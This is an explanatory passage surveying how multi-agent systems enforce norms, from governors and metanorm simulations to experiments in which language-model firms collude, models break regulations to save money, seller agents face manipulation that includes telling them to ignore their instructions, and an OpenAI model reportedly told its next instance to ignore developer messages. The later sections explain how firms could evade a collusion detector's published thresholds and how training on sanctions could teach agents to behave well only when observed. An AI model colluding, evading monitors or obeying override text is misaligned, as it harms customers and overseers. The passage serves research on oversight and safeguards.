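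In a market version of one of their examples, no account may be overdrawn, and a buyer with 100 in its account is considering a contract for 120. If the buyer signs, the seller ships the goods, and then the market charges the account. Nobody can cancel after signing, and the buyer can't add money. The buyer can also decline the contract and carry on.

| Steps the guard can see | What it does | Result |
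| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | Blocks the signing | The buyer declines and carries on |
| 2 | Allows the signing, then blocks the shipping | The contract is stuck |
| 1 | Allows the signing and shipping, then blocks the charge | The seller has shipped the goods and gets no money |

All three guards keep the account from being overdrawn, but the second and third act too late, when no permitted move is left. AMELI's scene managers check only the next message, so they depend on designers to keep such dead ends out of the protocol.

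A guard may need to look ahead as many steps as the system has states, which can take a lot of computation. For simple prohibitions such as this one, the designer can do this computation in advance. A program lists the forbidden states, then adds every state from which all next steps lead to a state on the list, and repeats this until the list stops growing. In the example, it starts with "overdrawn", then adds "shipped" and "signed". A guard with this list needs to look only one step ahead to block the signing.

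Some norms force a guard to block too early. Suppose a buyer must pay eventually but has no deadline. The buyer could always pay tomorrow, so a guard that always allows one more day can let it wait forever. A guard that insists on payment within a week prevents this, but also blocks a buyer that would have paid on the eighth day. Alechina and colleagues prove that, in general, no guard can enforce such norms without blocking some acceptable behaviour. If the norm sets a deadline, the guard can tell when the buyer has broken it.

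In the model, the system always takes one of the permitted steps, whereas a buyer in an open market can do nothing. The guard also needs a complete map of what can happen next, but an electronic institution has one only for its own conversations.

### One watcher per member, or fewer?

A dedicated watcher costs about as much for an honest member as for a cheat. Alechina and colleagues calculate when it is worth checking everything for accidental violations. If a check costs α and each violation does harm *C*, monitoring every post pays off when

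*C* > 1 + α/*b*.

The 1 is the benefit that the author loses when the site discards a bad post. With a checking cost of 0.1, the harm has to exceed 1.5 if one post in five is bad, but 101 if only one in a thousand is. Checking everything therefore makes sense when the checking cost is close to zero, as with bids of zero units, or when a single violation is very harmful, as with incompatible organs.

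For most other norms, a few shared watchers may be enough, as in the phone network. These watchers work by deterrence, so they must be hard for members to recognise.

Shared watchers have another advantage when a norm depends on what several members do. A watcher attached to robot 2 would have detected it entering office *a*, but would have needed robot 1's position to determine that the move was forbidden. A shared monitor had the robots' starting positions but missed the move itself. Dedicated watchers that report to a common record would have both, but would need to send more messages.

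Limited lookahead raises a similar problem, because someone else's step may close off a member's last way out. But one program can compute the list of dangerous states and give every governor a copy. The governors then need to compute little until the rules change, although each still needs to know the current state of the conversation.

Paying members to watch suits an operator that can't afford watchers and has norms whose violation is easy to prove. Members still have to spend their own time on checks and let strangers read their posts. If violations are deliberate, the operator also has to accept that some will succeed, which may be tolerable for misleading product descriptions but not for organ transplants.

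## Who answers for an enforcer that errs, colludes or does nothing?

Every enforcer added to a market can itself make mistakes, take sides or stop working. The market can penalise a defender for such failures, because a defender has duties of its own and something to lose. A governor or controller has neither, so whoever deployed it has to answer for its failures.

### Task, blame and sanction

Calling an agent "responsible" can mean that it has a task, that it is to blame for an outcome, or that it is liable to a sanction. A different party can be responsible in each sense. Suppose the small market hires a defender from an outside firm, then accidentally cuts off the defender's access to the payment records. The defender had the task of fining late buyers, the market is to blame for the missing fines, and the firm may owe a penalty under its contract.

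In *Group Norms for Multi-Agent Organisations*, Aldewereld, Dignum and Vasconcelos (2016) identify three sets of agents in a norm about a group. The addressees are the agents the norm applies to, the actors have to carry it out, and the responsibles make sure that this happens and can face sanctions if it doesn't. For example, children under 16 must attend school, so they are both addressees and actors, but their parents are the responsibles. When a removal company subcontracts the moving of a piano, the company is addressee and responsible, and the subcontractor is the actor.

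In this scheme, blame and sanctions both fall on the responsibles, but in one of the paper's examples the sanction also falls on those who aren't to blame. Every child must clean its own worktable, and if one doesn't, the whole class misses morning break. This gives the other children a reason to watch the careless one. A market could similarly withhold a bonus from all its defenders when one of them ignores a late buyer.

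Making an agent liable does little good if that agent has no power over the agents that do the work. In a cloud computing example, a computing officer and a domain expert are responsible for an experiment that needs storage, processing and data from other agents. The domain expert has to take charge because the computing officer has no power over the agents with the necessary capabilities. A firm liable for a governor whose rules it could not change would be in the same position as the computing officer.

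Aldewereld and colleagues would sanction everyone in a group equally if nobody did their part. But when several agents' actions add up to a forbidden result, they find it unclear whether to sanction the whole group or only the last to act. This matters if one agent judges late buyers and another collects the fines, because the collector always acts last, even when a wrongful fine is the judge's mistake.

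### Four failures in the small market

Most entries in this table follow from how each design works, rather than from an explicit rule about liability.

| Failure | Governor | Defender | Controller agent | Organisational agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A valid bid is blocked | The market's owner or the software's developers | Does not arise, because it blocks nothing | Does not arise, because it only reads messages | Whoever wrote the artifact's rule |
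| An innocent buyer is punished | Does not arise in AMELI's 2004 version, which has no penalties | The defender, if its duties forbid this | Nobody named | The agent that judged the case |
| A late buyer goes unpunished | Nobody, for the same reason | The defender | Nobody named | The agent watching the display, if it has a duty to act |
| The enforcer sides with a member | The market's owner | The defender, if an inspection exposes it | Ruled out by assumption | The agent that judged the case |

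When AMELI blocks a buyer's valid bid, the buyer at least learns why. If a designer mistyped the quantity limit, the governor reports the violated constraint, and the buyer's principal can complain to the owner. The governor isn't to blame, though its task was to pass on the bid. To recover the cost of a lost purchase, the buyer would need a contract that covers it, much as MASFIT's contracts cover unpaid fish.

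The defender's duty to check and fine doesn't forbid it to punish an innocent buyer. The market needs another norm, in Boella and van der Torre's notation:

O( not fine, penalty | buyer has paid )

Penalising the defender doesn't repay the buyer, though. Derakhshan, Bench-Capon and McBurney (2013), in *Dynamic assignment of roles, rights and responsibilities in normative multi-agent systems*, distinguish sanctions that deter violations from those that compensate for the harm, such as a library fine for a late book. The market would need to both penalise the defender and refund the buyer.

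A controller agent's mistake is harder to undo. One false report lowers the member's reputation with a neighbour by 0.02, and the member has to obey the rule twice to regain it. If the report takes the member's reputation below 0.5, the neighbour drops the member for good. Grizard and colleagues describe no way for a member to contest a report.

When a late buyer goes unpunished, the unpaid debt remains as evidence on the governor's list or, in systems that use organisational artifacts, on the NormativeBoard. But if a controller agent stops reporting, its member's reputation doesn't change, so the neighbours' controllers can't easily tell whether the controller has failed or its member has had nothing to do.

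An enforcer attached to one member has the most opportunity to take that member's side. In the 2004 version of AMELI, a corrupt governor could not get a forbidden message through, because the scene manager tests every message. It could do more damage in the later version, where governors do more of the checking.

### Duties assigned while the market runs

A market can put its enforcers' duties in the same rule book as everyone else's. Derakhshan and colleagues designed a layer of software for this that can sit on top of any multi-agent system. Designers write conditional norms for each role in advance, and the software assigns them to agents as events occur. Two norms from their auction example look like this in simplified form:

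```
Norm 1:  IF    a bid is not the highest
         THEN  the auctioneer is OBLIGED to reject it

Norm 2:  IF    the auctioneer does not reject a lower bid
         THEN  punish the auctioneer
```

When a low bid arrives, a rule engine activates Norm 1 and assigns the obligation to whichever agent is the auctioneer at that moment. Rejecting the bid ends the obligation. The software also tells agents their current rights, which correspond to other agents' duties. If an adjudicator must decide a benefit claim within a set time, the claimant has a right to a decision by then. A buyer that complains about a fine could have the same right.

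But the method assigns duties only to external agents. Derakhshan and colleagues assume that internal agents, which the system's designers built, always obey the rules, and they rely on these agents to carry out the punishments. Norm 2 would therefore bind an auctioneer built by an outsider, but not the market's own auction manager.

### The trusted third party

Other designs also assume that the enforcer can be trusted. Perreau de Pinninck and colleagues point out that in AMELI and S-Moise+, a trusted component built by the system's designer mediates every interaction. Grizard and colleagues explicitly assume both that a trusted third party deploys the controller agents and that the agents themselves are trustworthy. The second assumption doesn't follow from the first, since an honest third party can deploy faulty agents or lose control of them to an attacker.

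Internet providers, which Grizard and colleagues suggest as hosts, already carry the messages, but they would be watching their own paying customers. The market's operator knows the rules best, but it earns fees from large buyers. An association run jointly by buyers and sellers has less reason to favour either side, though its members might use it to keep out competitors. A specialist company would risk its reputation by doing bad work, but only if outsiders could detect it.

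If the assumption is false, a controller needs to lie only occasionally. In the file-sharing experiment, a member that drops half of its neighbours' queries loses 0.005 of reputation per query on average. If its controller reports one violation in three as compliance, the loss disappears:

0.01 × (1/2 + 1/6) − 0.02 × 1/3 = 0

The member could then keep dropping half the queries indefinitely. A hostile controller could also get an honest member excluded with 16 false reports in a row, which would lower the member's reputation from 0.8 to below 0.5.

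Neighbouring controllers could expose such lies by comparing records. If member B sends A a query, B's controller records it leaving, and the controllers of A's other neighbours record it arriving if A passes it on. The published design does not include this comparison, which would fail if those controllers were corrupt too.

Perreau de Pinninck and colleagues use evidence that doesn't depend on a third party. An agent that hears a complaint can ask for a copy of the interaction signed by both sides. The signed copy proves what the two agents said to each other, but not whether the goods arrived.

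### Who watches the watchers?

Without a third party that everyone trusts, someone has to enforce the enforcers' duties. Perreau de Pinninck and colleagues point out that a norm telling agents to enforce norms only moves the problem up a level, as an inspector above the defenders would. Designers can stop this regress with a top authority, peers who punish one another for leniency, or public records and a right of appeal.

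### Institutions that regulate institutions

The authority at the top can be an institution whose norms regulate another institution's norms. *A Framework for Institutions Governing Institutions* (King, Li and colleagues, 2015) arranges institutions in tiers. Tier 1 imposes norms on agents, tier 2 regulates which norms tier 1 may impose, and further tiers can follow. In the paper's example, a customer wants people to photograph weather damage with their phones. The tier 1 contract obliges a phone's owner to reveal their location on request. The owner's service policy, at tier 2, forbids the contract from imposing that obligation while the owner is somewhere sensitive.

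The small market could join a federation that protects buyers from hasty fines. In the notation that King and colleagues use, obl(*x*, *y*) means that *x* must happen before *y*, and pro(*x*, *y*) means that it must not:

```
Tier 1 (market):      obl( pay_fine(buyer), friday )

Tier 2 (federation):  pro( obl( pay_fine(buyer), friday ),
                           hearing(buyer) )
```

The market obliges the buyer to pay a fine before Friday. The federation forbids the market from imposing that fine before the buyer has had a hearing. Software uses a list of events to work out which norms the market imposed and when, and records a violation if the market imposed the fine before the hearing.

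The federation's norm doesn't block the fine. The market can rewrite its rule, or keep it if it gains more than it loses by not complying. King, De Vos and colleagues also mention annulling the offending legislation, which is a stronger response. *Governing Governance* (King, 2016) adds a method for finding the smallest change that would make an institution's rules comply. It also covers when a rule change is itself legal, as when a government's vote counts as enacting a new law. A federation could use such rules to stop a market from shortening its payment deadline without notice.

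No tier oversees the highest one, and a federation that ignores the violations its software records is as useless as an idle defender. The check also depends on an accurate list of events, so a market could pass by recording a hearing that never took place. Even the photography example assumes a trusted third party, which confirms that the phone's owner is somewhere sensitive without revealing where.

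*Holonic Institutions for Multi-Scale Polycentric Self-Governance* (2015) draws on Elinor Ostrom's idea of governance with several centres. It nests institutions inside one another and uses energy distribution as a case study. Several centres could check one another, but each could also leave a problem to the others.

### Peers who punish leniency

In *An Evolutionary Approach to Norms*, Axelrod (1986) simulated a group of 20 players with no central authority. Each player had four chances to cheat. Cheating earned 3 points and took 1 from every other player. Any player that noticed could give up 2 points to take 9 from the cheat. A player's "boldness" determined how much risk of being noticed it accepted, and its "vengefulness" was its chance of punishing a cheat it had noticed. Successful strategies replaced unsuccessful ones, and small random changes introduced new ones.

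The threat of punishment made players less bold at first. But players that left punishing to others avoided the loss that came with it, so vengefulness declined and cheating could return. Axelrod then added a metanorm, a norm about enforcing norms. Players could now also punish anyone who saw cheating and didn't punish it, with the same loss for the punisher and the same penalty for the punished. In all five runs, the norm against cheating became established.

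This result requires each player to be equally vengeful towards cheats and towards players who don't punish them. Without that link, Axelrod warns, players could first stop punishing leniency and then stop punishing cheating. A developer could build the link into its own agents, but the designer of an open market can't build it into agents that other people make.

Galan and Izquierdo (2005), in *Appearances Can Be Deceiving*, repeated the simulation 1,000 times for up to a million generations, whereas Axelrod had run it five times for 100. After 100 generations the norm was almost always established, but in the long run it usually collapsed. The payoffs help to explain why. Let *S* be the chance that any one player notices a particular act of cheating. If everyone punishes, cheating puts a player ahead of the others when

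3 + 1 + 2*S* > 19 × 9 × *S*, so *S* < 4/169, or about 2.4%.

The left side adds up the cheat's gain, another player's loss and that player's expected cost of punishing. The right side is the punishment the cheat can expect from 19 players. A player that notices the cheating and keeps quiet saves 2 points but risks punishment from 18 others, so keeping quiet pays when

18 × 9 × *S* < 2, so *S* < 1/81, or about 1.2%.

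Once players cheat only when they are very unlikely to be noticed, they can safely let other cheats go unpunished. Players then become less vengeful, and cheating returns. Galan and Izquierdo also found that the norm collapsed quickly when they cut both the penalty for leniency and the punisher's own loss to a tenth. Raising the reward for cheating from 3 to 10 preserved the norm in almost all runs. Players then cheated at greater risk of being noticed, so those that let them go unpunished were more likely to be noticed too. Alechina and colleagues' token scheme likewise needs some violations to keep its checkers working.

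*Establishing norms with metanorms in distributed computational systems* (2015) argues that Axelrod's model doesn't suit real systems such as electronic markets. The paper's version lets agents learn, and they can punish leniency only if they observed the original violation. In the small market, a seller could punish a defender for ignoring a late buyer only if the seller knew the buyer was late.

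Researchers have since tried peer punishment with language models. In *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies*, Warnakulasuriya, Dissanayake and colleagues (2025) had eight agents in two groups split restaurant bills, so anyone who ordered the expensive meal passed part of its cost to the others. Agents called moralists punished both those who ordered the expensive meal and those who failed to punish them for it. Punishment reinforced cooperation in various mixtures of strategies. However, the prompts told the moralists what to do, so the experiment provides little evidence on whether agents would start enforcing a metanorm without instructions.

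Another experiment shows how a metanorm can go wrong. In *Evolution of Social Norms in LLM Agents using Natural Language* (2024), GPT-4 agents played Axelrod's game and discussed their decisions. In groups where almost everyone cheated, agents punished those who had punished cheating, whom they saw as disrupting order. They also protected agents that shared their cheating strategy. Peers may therefore enforce what most of them want instead of the official norm.

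Peers may also punish the wrong agents. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) describes a game in which agents contribute to a common pot and can then pay to punish one another. Agents running on models with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters punished generous contributors more than they punished stingy ones. They showed almost no tendency to retaliate, so fear of revenge would not have been the main obstacle to enforcement. The leading models of 2026 are much larger and may behave differently.

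Axelrod considers law a useful supplement to peer enforcement because paid specialists, such as inspectors and judges, find and punish violations. He suggests that law works best against rare but serious violations, and informal norms against frequent small ones. A market could let its members punish late replies and employ defenders to deal with large unpaid debts.

### Public records and appeals

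A public record lets outsiders help monitor the enforcer. If the market publishes every blocked bid, fine and waived fine, with reasons, sellers can check whether a defender excuses large buyers more often than small ones. This works only if the enforcer can't alter the record later.

An appeal lets a member get a wrong decision changed. Even without one, a time limit keeps a mistaken exclusion from being permanent. The ancient Athenians banished people by popular vote without a trial, but let them return after ten years with their status intact. Perreau de Pinninck and colleagues set no time limit on ostracism and let each agent decide whether to readmit a violator.

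Take the earlier example of 100 late buyers, ten of them with a good excuse, and a judge who gets one case in five wrong. Suppose the buyers this judge fines can appeal to a second judge who is just as unreliable but makes mistakes independently. The fine is 30, and the market may charge a fee of 8, which buyers get back if they win:

| | No appeal | Free appeal | Appeal with a fee of 8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
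| Buyers with a good excuse who are still fined | 2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Other buyers who are still fined | 72 | 57.6 | 72 |
| Appeals heard | 0 | 74 | 2 |

The fee deters buyers without a good excuse, because an appeal would on average gain them 30 × 1/5 = 6 and cost them 8 × 4/5 = 6.4. A buyer with a good excuse can expect to gain 24 and lose 1.6, so it still appeals. The calculation assumes that buyers know whether their excuse is good.

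An appeal goes to a second judge, which is also an enforcer that can err or take bribes, so someone must still check that judge. If both judges rely on the same faulty payment record, they will probably make the same mistake. Publishing the record lets competitors see what each buyer bids and pays.

A buyer will not appeal when a defender wrongly decides not to fine it, so the market would have to let unpaid sellers appeal against such decisions.

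## Do the guarantees hold whatever agents take part?

An enforcer outside the participating agents can apply its rules without knowing how those agents work, so its guarantees should hold for any agent, whether a simple program or a large language model. For AMELI and other early systems, this claim rested on the design, in which a governor checks an agent's messages but never its internal workings.

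The claim is stronger for some norms than for others. A governor can block a bid for zero units without the buyer's cooperation, but a fine for late payment works only if the buyer responds to fines.

Agents built on language models are a hard case for the claim that the guarantees hold whatever agents take part. According to *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025), designers of classic multi-agent systems wrote norms in formal logic, whereas language-model agents now receive instructions as natural-language prompts. Unlike a governor, a rule in a prompt does not constrain the agent from outside, because the agent has to interpret the rule and can disregard it.

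### Changing the agents and keeping the rules

*Where Reliability Lives* reports experiments in a simulated mining settlement whose inhabitants draw water, dig ore and haul it. Every action they attempt goes to a ledger, which checks it against the state of the simulated world. The ledger adds valid actions to the settlement's official history. It refuses all others and gives a reason that a program can read. The researchers chose five properties in advance that the ledger was supposed to guarantee:

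- There is only one official history.
- Every invalid action meets a refusal with a reason.
- The ledger's records are enough to work out what each inhabitant still has to do.
- The ledger never accepts the same piece of work twice.
- The ledger never accepts a false claim that a duty is complete.

They then kept the ledger the same and changed the inhabitants in four ways:

| Change to the inhabitants | Effect on their behaviour |
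| --- | --- |
| Removing the filter that decides which observations become lasting beliefs | Stored beliefs rose from 817 to 44,021 on average, and accepted actions fell from 16.7 to 5.7 a week |
| Stopping their programs in the middle of a task and starting fresh ones | Work resumed 20 simulated minutes after the stop |
| Replacing their programs with a language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash | Accepted actions rose from between 16 and 18 a week to between 321 and 429 |
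| Telling them about a batch of goods that did not exist | Inhabitants that trusted the source made about 900 futile attempts each week to act on it, and those that distrusted it made none |

All five properties held in every run. In the last experiment, the ledger refused all 5,455 attempts that relied on the false information.

The researchers anticipate the objection that the ledger's refusals prove nothing because they built it to refuse invalid actions. They reply that programmers also build databases to keep data consistent, and it is still worth testing whether they do under load. By that standard, the evidence is uneven. The ledger faced thousands of invalid actions, but all 2,581 of the language model's claims to have completed a duty were true, so the check for false claims was never tested on one.

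The guarantees also don't ensure that the inhabitants do their work. Those with overloaded memories drew less water, and the settlement's public assessment of its water supply came out worse.

The ledger also had to refuse some inhabitants more often than others. About 40 times per run, the original programs asked for a resource that was already reserved, and the ledger refused each time. The language model made at most three such requests.

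Identifying who had done something was much less reliable than refusing invalid actions. In separate experiments without language models, saboteurs cut the mine's supports at night, and a tribunal later had to explain why parts of the mine had collapsed. At first it blamed innocent inhabitants in 44 of 107 cases of sabotage. That number fell to 4 after the researchers added a rule that kept the previous safety reading alongside each new one, so that a sudden change prompted a closer inspection.

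The tribunal also used the inhabitants' beliefs as evidence. When the researchers made the saboteurs' tool marks unreadable, a tribunal with access to these beliefs blamed innocent inhabitants in 60 of 102 cases. A tribunal without access blamed nobody and left all 102 unexplained. The beliefs became useful when the researchers added eyewitnesses. The tribunal then based 32 verdicts on what an eyewitness had seen, and identified the right saboteur in all of them. An institution's findings of fact depend on what its members know, even though its power to refuse may not depend on them.

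None of the experiments rewarded an agent for getting round the ledger. *Organizational Control Layer* (Shi, Mo and colleagues, 2026) came closer by testing a filter in hostile negotiations. A language model acted as a seller, and 50 simulated buyers tried to manipulate it, for example by inventing a personal crisis, asking for its bank details or telling it to ignore its instructions. The filter checked each of the seller's actions before it took effect. If the seller offered $85 when its minimum was $90, the filter changed the offer to $90.

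In tests with GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 and Qwen 3.5, the filter cut the share of negotiations with an unsafe action from 88% to 0% and raised the share that ended in a valid agreement from 12% to 96%. Blocking alone was less effective, because a seller whose offer is blocked still needs an offer it can make.

This is good evidence that a filter can work with different models, but the zero result applies only to limits the filter could check. The filter had access to the seller's minimum price, which a filter that read only the conversation would not have. Also, the seller did not try to fool the filter, although the buyers tried to fool the seller.

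### Stated and enforced rules in a market

The experiment in *Institutional AI* tested whether sanctions could change how language models behave when they are free to break the rule. A companion paper with the same main title argues for enforcement across the whole system because agents that each pass safety checks alone may still drift into collusion when they interact.

In the experiment, language models ran firms in Cournot competition, where firms choose how much to produce rather than what price to charge. The price falls as total output rises, so each firm's profit also depends on how much its rivals produce.

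The experiment had two firms and two products. In the earlier study it set out to replicate, each firm could make one product for 40 per unit and the other for 50, and the price of a product was 100 minus half its total output. With these figures, two firms that compete in both products each earn about 1,444 per round. If each makes only its cheaper product, both earn 1,800, and customers pay 70 per unit instead of about 63. The firms can't talk to each other, but each can see what the other produced, so they may settle into this division without agreeing to it.

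The researchers compared three conditions. With no rule, the firms tried only to maximise their long-run profit. With a stated rule, their prompts also prohibited them from colluding, dividing the market or restricting output, and warned that their decisions might be monitored. With an enforced rule, the institution could impose sanctions.

The experiments used GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, pairing each model with itself and with each of the others. Each of the six pairings played 15 times under each set of conditions, for a total of 90 runs per set.

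#### From evidence to a fine

Enforcement worked like this:

1. Before the first round, the institution published a file containing a governance graph. The graph lists the states a firm can be in (active, warned, fined, suspended or recovering), the permitted moves between them and the sanction attached to each.
2. In each round, a program called the Oracle examined the firms' past output. It looked for firms changing output in the same direction at once, firms keeping their outputs unusually similar, one firm dominating a product, and a firm concentrating on one product. The Oracle used fixed thresholds and no language model.
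3. If the figures crossed a threshold, the Oracle opened a case, and rules in the published file selected a move on the graph.
4. A program called the Controller, unrelated to the controllers in earlier sections, checked that the graph allowed this move and carried it out. It could not apply a sanction that the graph didn't list.
5. The Controller recorded the case and the move in an append-only log, which accepts new entries but does not allow anyone to alter old ones.
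6. A notice in each firm's next prompt gave the status of both firms.

A warning cost nothing. Fines took 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profit, with a minimum of $200, and a suspended firm could not produce anything for several rounds. A firm earned a credit after two rounds of improved behaviour and could use it to lower its fine by one level.

The researchers express the condition for deterrence as

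*pS* ≥ Δπ

where *p* is the chance of a sanction, *S* is what the sanction costs the firm, and Δπ is the extra profit from colluding. In the example, Δπ is 1,800 − 1,444 = 356. If each round is treated separately, the lowest fine costs a colluding firm 630, so it deters when the chance of a fine is above 56%. The highest fine costs 1,800 and deters when the chance is above 20%.

#### What happened to collusion

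The researchers scored each run from 0 (no sign of collusion) to 4 (severe), based on how far firms specialised and dominated products beyond what competition would produce. If the firms in the example divided the market completely, the run would score 4.

| Models running the two firms | No rule | Stated rule | Enforced rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grok-4 Fast, both firms | 3.20 | 2.40 | 1.53 |
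| GPT-5 Mini, both firms | 2.93 | 3.60 | 2.07 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, both firms | 2.80 | 2.73 | 1.93 |
| GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.60 | 3.47 | 1.87 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-4 Fast | 3.13 | 3.20 | 1.93 |
| Grok-4 Fast and GPT-5 Mini | 2.93 | 2.73 | 1.60 |
| All 90 runs | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |

Stating the rule made little difference overall. Collusion was severe in 50% of runs with no rule, 44.4% with a stated rule and 5.6% with an enforced one. Two copies of GPT-5 Mini colluded more when told not to, though with 15 runs per pairing this could be chance.

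Enforcement also made the outcome depend less on the models. The average scores of the six pairings ranged from 2.40 to 3.60 under the stated rule, but only from 1.53 to 2.07 under the enforced one. These results support the claim that external enforcement works for different kinds of agent, but compliance was far from guaranteed. The Controller acted in 81 of the 90 runs, issuing 303 warnings and 427 fines, and about a quarter of the runs still scored 3 or 4.

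The experiment cannot show how much of the improvement came from the fines. The stated rule was a fixed text, while firms under enforcement received a new notice every round that included their current status and advice to diversify. Runs with the same notices but no fines would have separated the two effects.

The score also uses much the same figures as the Oracle's signals, so a firm that learned to avoid the signals would improve its score even if it found another way to keep prices high. The firms' combined profits were 16% lower under enforcement than with no rule, which suggests that they competed harder, but the fines may account for part of the drop.

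### Different responses to the same penalty

*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) reports similar results from a market in which firms run by DeepSeek-V3.1 set prices. A regulator that existed only in the prompt reduced overpricing but didn't end it. Penalties that lowered the firms' actual payoffs worked better, and changing the structure of the market worked better still. A designer who can add competitors may therefore reduce overpricing more that way than by adding an enforcer.

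Real fines did much less in *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026), where a language model called the Warden fined firms in a pricing market. The fines generally had a minor effect, and under some of the firms' prompts they brought no improvement. One possible reason is that they amounted to only a few percent of overall profit, whereas a fine in the Cournot market took at least 35% of a round's profit. The two experiments also used different detectors and kinds of competition, so the size of the fines may not fully explain the difference.

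How an agent responds to a penalty also depends on the model it runs on. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026), twelve language models recommended suppliers to employees of a simulated company. A regulation in the prompt required suppliers with an environmental certificate. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200, and the cheapest uncertified one $2,800.

When the prompt gave the requirement but no penalty, ten of the twelve models always complied. When it also included a $2,400 fine and a low chance of detection, compliance fell from 100% to 34% for Gemini 3 Flash and to 48% for Gemma 4, while five models still complied every time. The fine was equal to the saving, so an agent that expected to escape it most of the time would gain on average by breaking the rule. When the fine was larger and detection likely, Gemini 3 Flash again complied every time.

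Nobody paid a fine in these trials, so they show how models react to a description of a penalty rather than to losing money. News of another company's fine could have a strong effect. In one version of the test, with a neutrally worded regulation and a weak penalty, Grok 4.1 Fast complied 8% of the time, and adding this news raised compliance to 92%. A market might therefore deter some agents better by publishing the fines it has collected than by publishing its list of penalties.

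However, fines from other agents and rules in a prompt are both weak defences against pressure from an agent's own user. With the same neutral wording and weak penalty, Okamoto and colleagues found that no model followed the rule more than 9% of the time when an employee said the purchase was urgent. A filter that rejected orders to uncertified suppliers would have blocked these orders from all twelve models.

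### When a language model does the enforcing

The Oracle and the Controller are ordinary programs, so they work the same way whichever models run the firms. The behavior of an enforcer built on a language model does depend on which models run the firms.

Fei, Guo and Xiao (2026), in *When Agents Evolve, Institutions Follow*, organised teams of agents after seven historical forms of government and compared them with a single agent. The teams worked on shared tasks such as drafting emails and editing files, so the study is not about punishing violations. But two of the structures include reviewers that can reject other agents' work, much as an enforcer rejects a message. The table shows the average score, in percent, on a set of 23 tasks:

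| Structure | How the agents work | MiniMax M2.5 | Kimi K2.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single agent | One agent does everything | 31.1 | 21.7 | 63.8 |
| Qin-Han China | In a chain, with an observer | 79.5 | 30.2 | 65.3 |
| Soviet Union | In a chain | 61.6 | 8.7 | 63.4 |
| Mongol Empire | In a longer chain | 59.3 | 67.3 | 46.3 |
| Tang China | A reviewer can send plans back for revision | 88.2 | 21.6 | 27.2 |
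| United States | Any of five reviewers can end the task | 43.0 | 13.0 | 51.1 |
| Edo Japan | Separate units work in parallel | 83.7 | 12.3 | 87.7 |
| Athens | Seven agents vote on a proposal | 68.4 | 12.9 | 57.9 |

The best structure differed for each model. The Tang structure came first with MiniMax M2.5 but last with Gemini 2.5 Flash. With Kimi K2.5, the Tang structure's reviewer rejected plans up to 15 times in a row, and 18 of the 23 tasks ran out of steps without an approval. On a second set of 104 harder tasks, the gap between the best and worst structures shrank from about 60 percentage points to between 8 and 12, and the best structure changed again for every model. Each combination ran only once, so small differences are unreliable, but the Tang structure's collapse is too large to dismiss.

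Fei and colleagues' software has an optional feature that approves a plan after a set number of refusals, so that it isn't rejected endlessly. This is reasonable for a reviewer of drafts, but a governor with the same feature would let a member send any forbidden message by repeating it often enough.

To guard against false reports, Ye and Steinhardt had a small language model examine each report before the accused agent could be removed. They tested this and other mechanisms in three simulated settings, where agents competed for attention on social media, for chatbot users or for fish in a shared lake. Half of the agents in each setting were misaligned. These agents had either been trained on bad examples from unrelated subjects or been instructed to win at all costs, and some of the instructions suggested abusing the reports.

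One mechanism also removed any agent whose report the checker rejected. Its score for distinguishing good agents from bad ones, where 1 is no better than chance, ranged from 0.72 to 6.83 depending on the setting and the kind of misaligned agent. It worked best when agents had explicit instructions to abuse the reports, since each false report could get its sender removed. But it also removed honest agents that had made a mistake.

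Another mechanism gave more weight to reports from agents that had been right before. It calculated an agent's reputation as

(2 + *v*) / (3 + *v* + *k* × (1 + 2 + … + *f*))

where *v* is the number of valid reports, *f* the number of false ones and *k* a penalty factor. A new agent starts at 2/3. If *k* is 3, an agent with five valid reports and no false ones has a reputation of 7/8, or 0.88, but two false reports bring it down to 7/17, or 0.41. Each further false report adds more to the bottom of the fraction than the one before, so an agent cannot keep its influence by mixing true accusations with false ones.

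This mechanism scored between 1.77 and 4.47 and came first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations of setting and misaligned agent. The designer of an open market doesn't know which agents will join, so this mechanism's steadier performance is more useful than the other mechanism's occasional higher score.

### Agents that adapt to the detector

The Oracle reads only numbers, so it can't misread language, and it can catch firms that collude without exchanging messages. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* identifies such collusion as a weakness of monitoring that looks for communication. But a norm such as "no false product descriptions" requires an enforcer that can read. Even the model that Ye and Steinhardt used to measure violations disagreed with a more expensive one on 11% to 19% of the agents, mostly because it missed violations. They did not test agents that try to deceive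 the checking model directly, which is a serious omission because agents in a market could write their messages to do so.

An agent can also adapt to a detector that relies on numerical measures. The institution in the Cournot market reduced a firm's fine only if the concentration of sales fell to 0.65 or less. This concentration is the sum of the two firms' squared market shares, so it is 0.5 when they split a product's sales equally and 1 when one firm sells all of it. A firm can hold 77% of a product's sales and still meet the limit, because 0.77² + 0.23² is just under 0.65. In the example with costs of 40 and 50, the lower-cost firm would have 64% under competition.

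*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends hiding the conditions that trigger an intervention so that agents cannot exploit them. The Cournot institution instead published its rules, although its notices to firms named the types of behaviour it monitored, not the exact thresholds. Hiding the thresholds would make them harder to exploit, but a firm could not check whether its fine was correct. Firms might also eventually work out a fixed threshold by noticing when they were fined.

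The Cournot market was easy to monitor because it had only two firms, no newcomers and no private messages, and the firms ran on small models from 2025. The researchers acknowledge that agents may learn to exploit fixed thresholds, and propose tests with more firms and with communication between them.

They also suggest using the institution's sanctions to train future agents. But *Rewarded for Not Getting Caught* (2026) argues that this kind of training rewards an agent for following a norm only where someone would notice a violation, so the agent may learn to behave well only under observation. It proposes enforcing norms separately from training, using records that the agent cannot write. It cites an unreleased OpenAI model that sometimes used its own summaries to tell the next instance to ignore the developer's messages, a behavior OpenAI suspects was a bug.

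The append-only log in the Cournot market meets the requirement about records, because the firms can't edit it. Training firms on the Oracle's findings would end the separation from training. A firm trained this way might learn to hold 77% of a product's sales instead of 100%.
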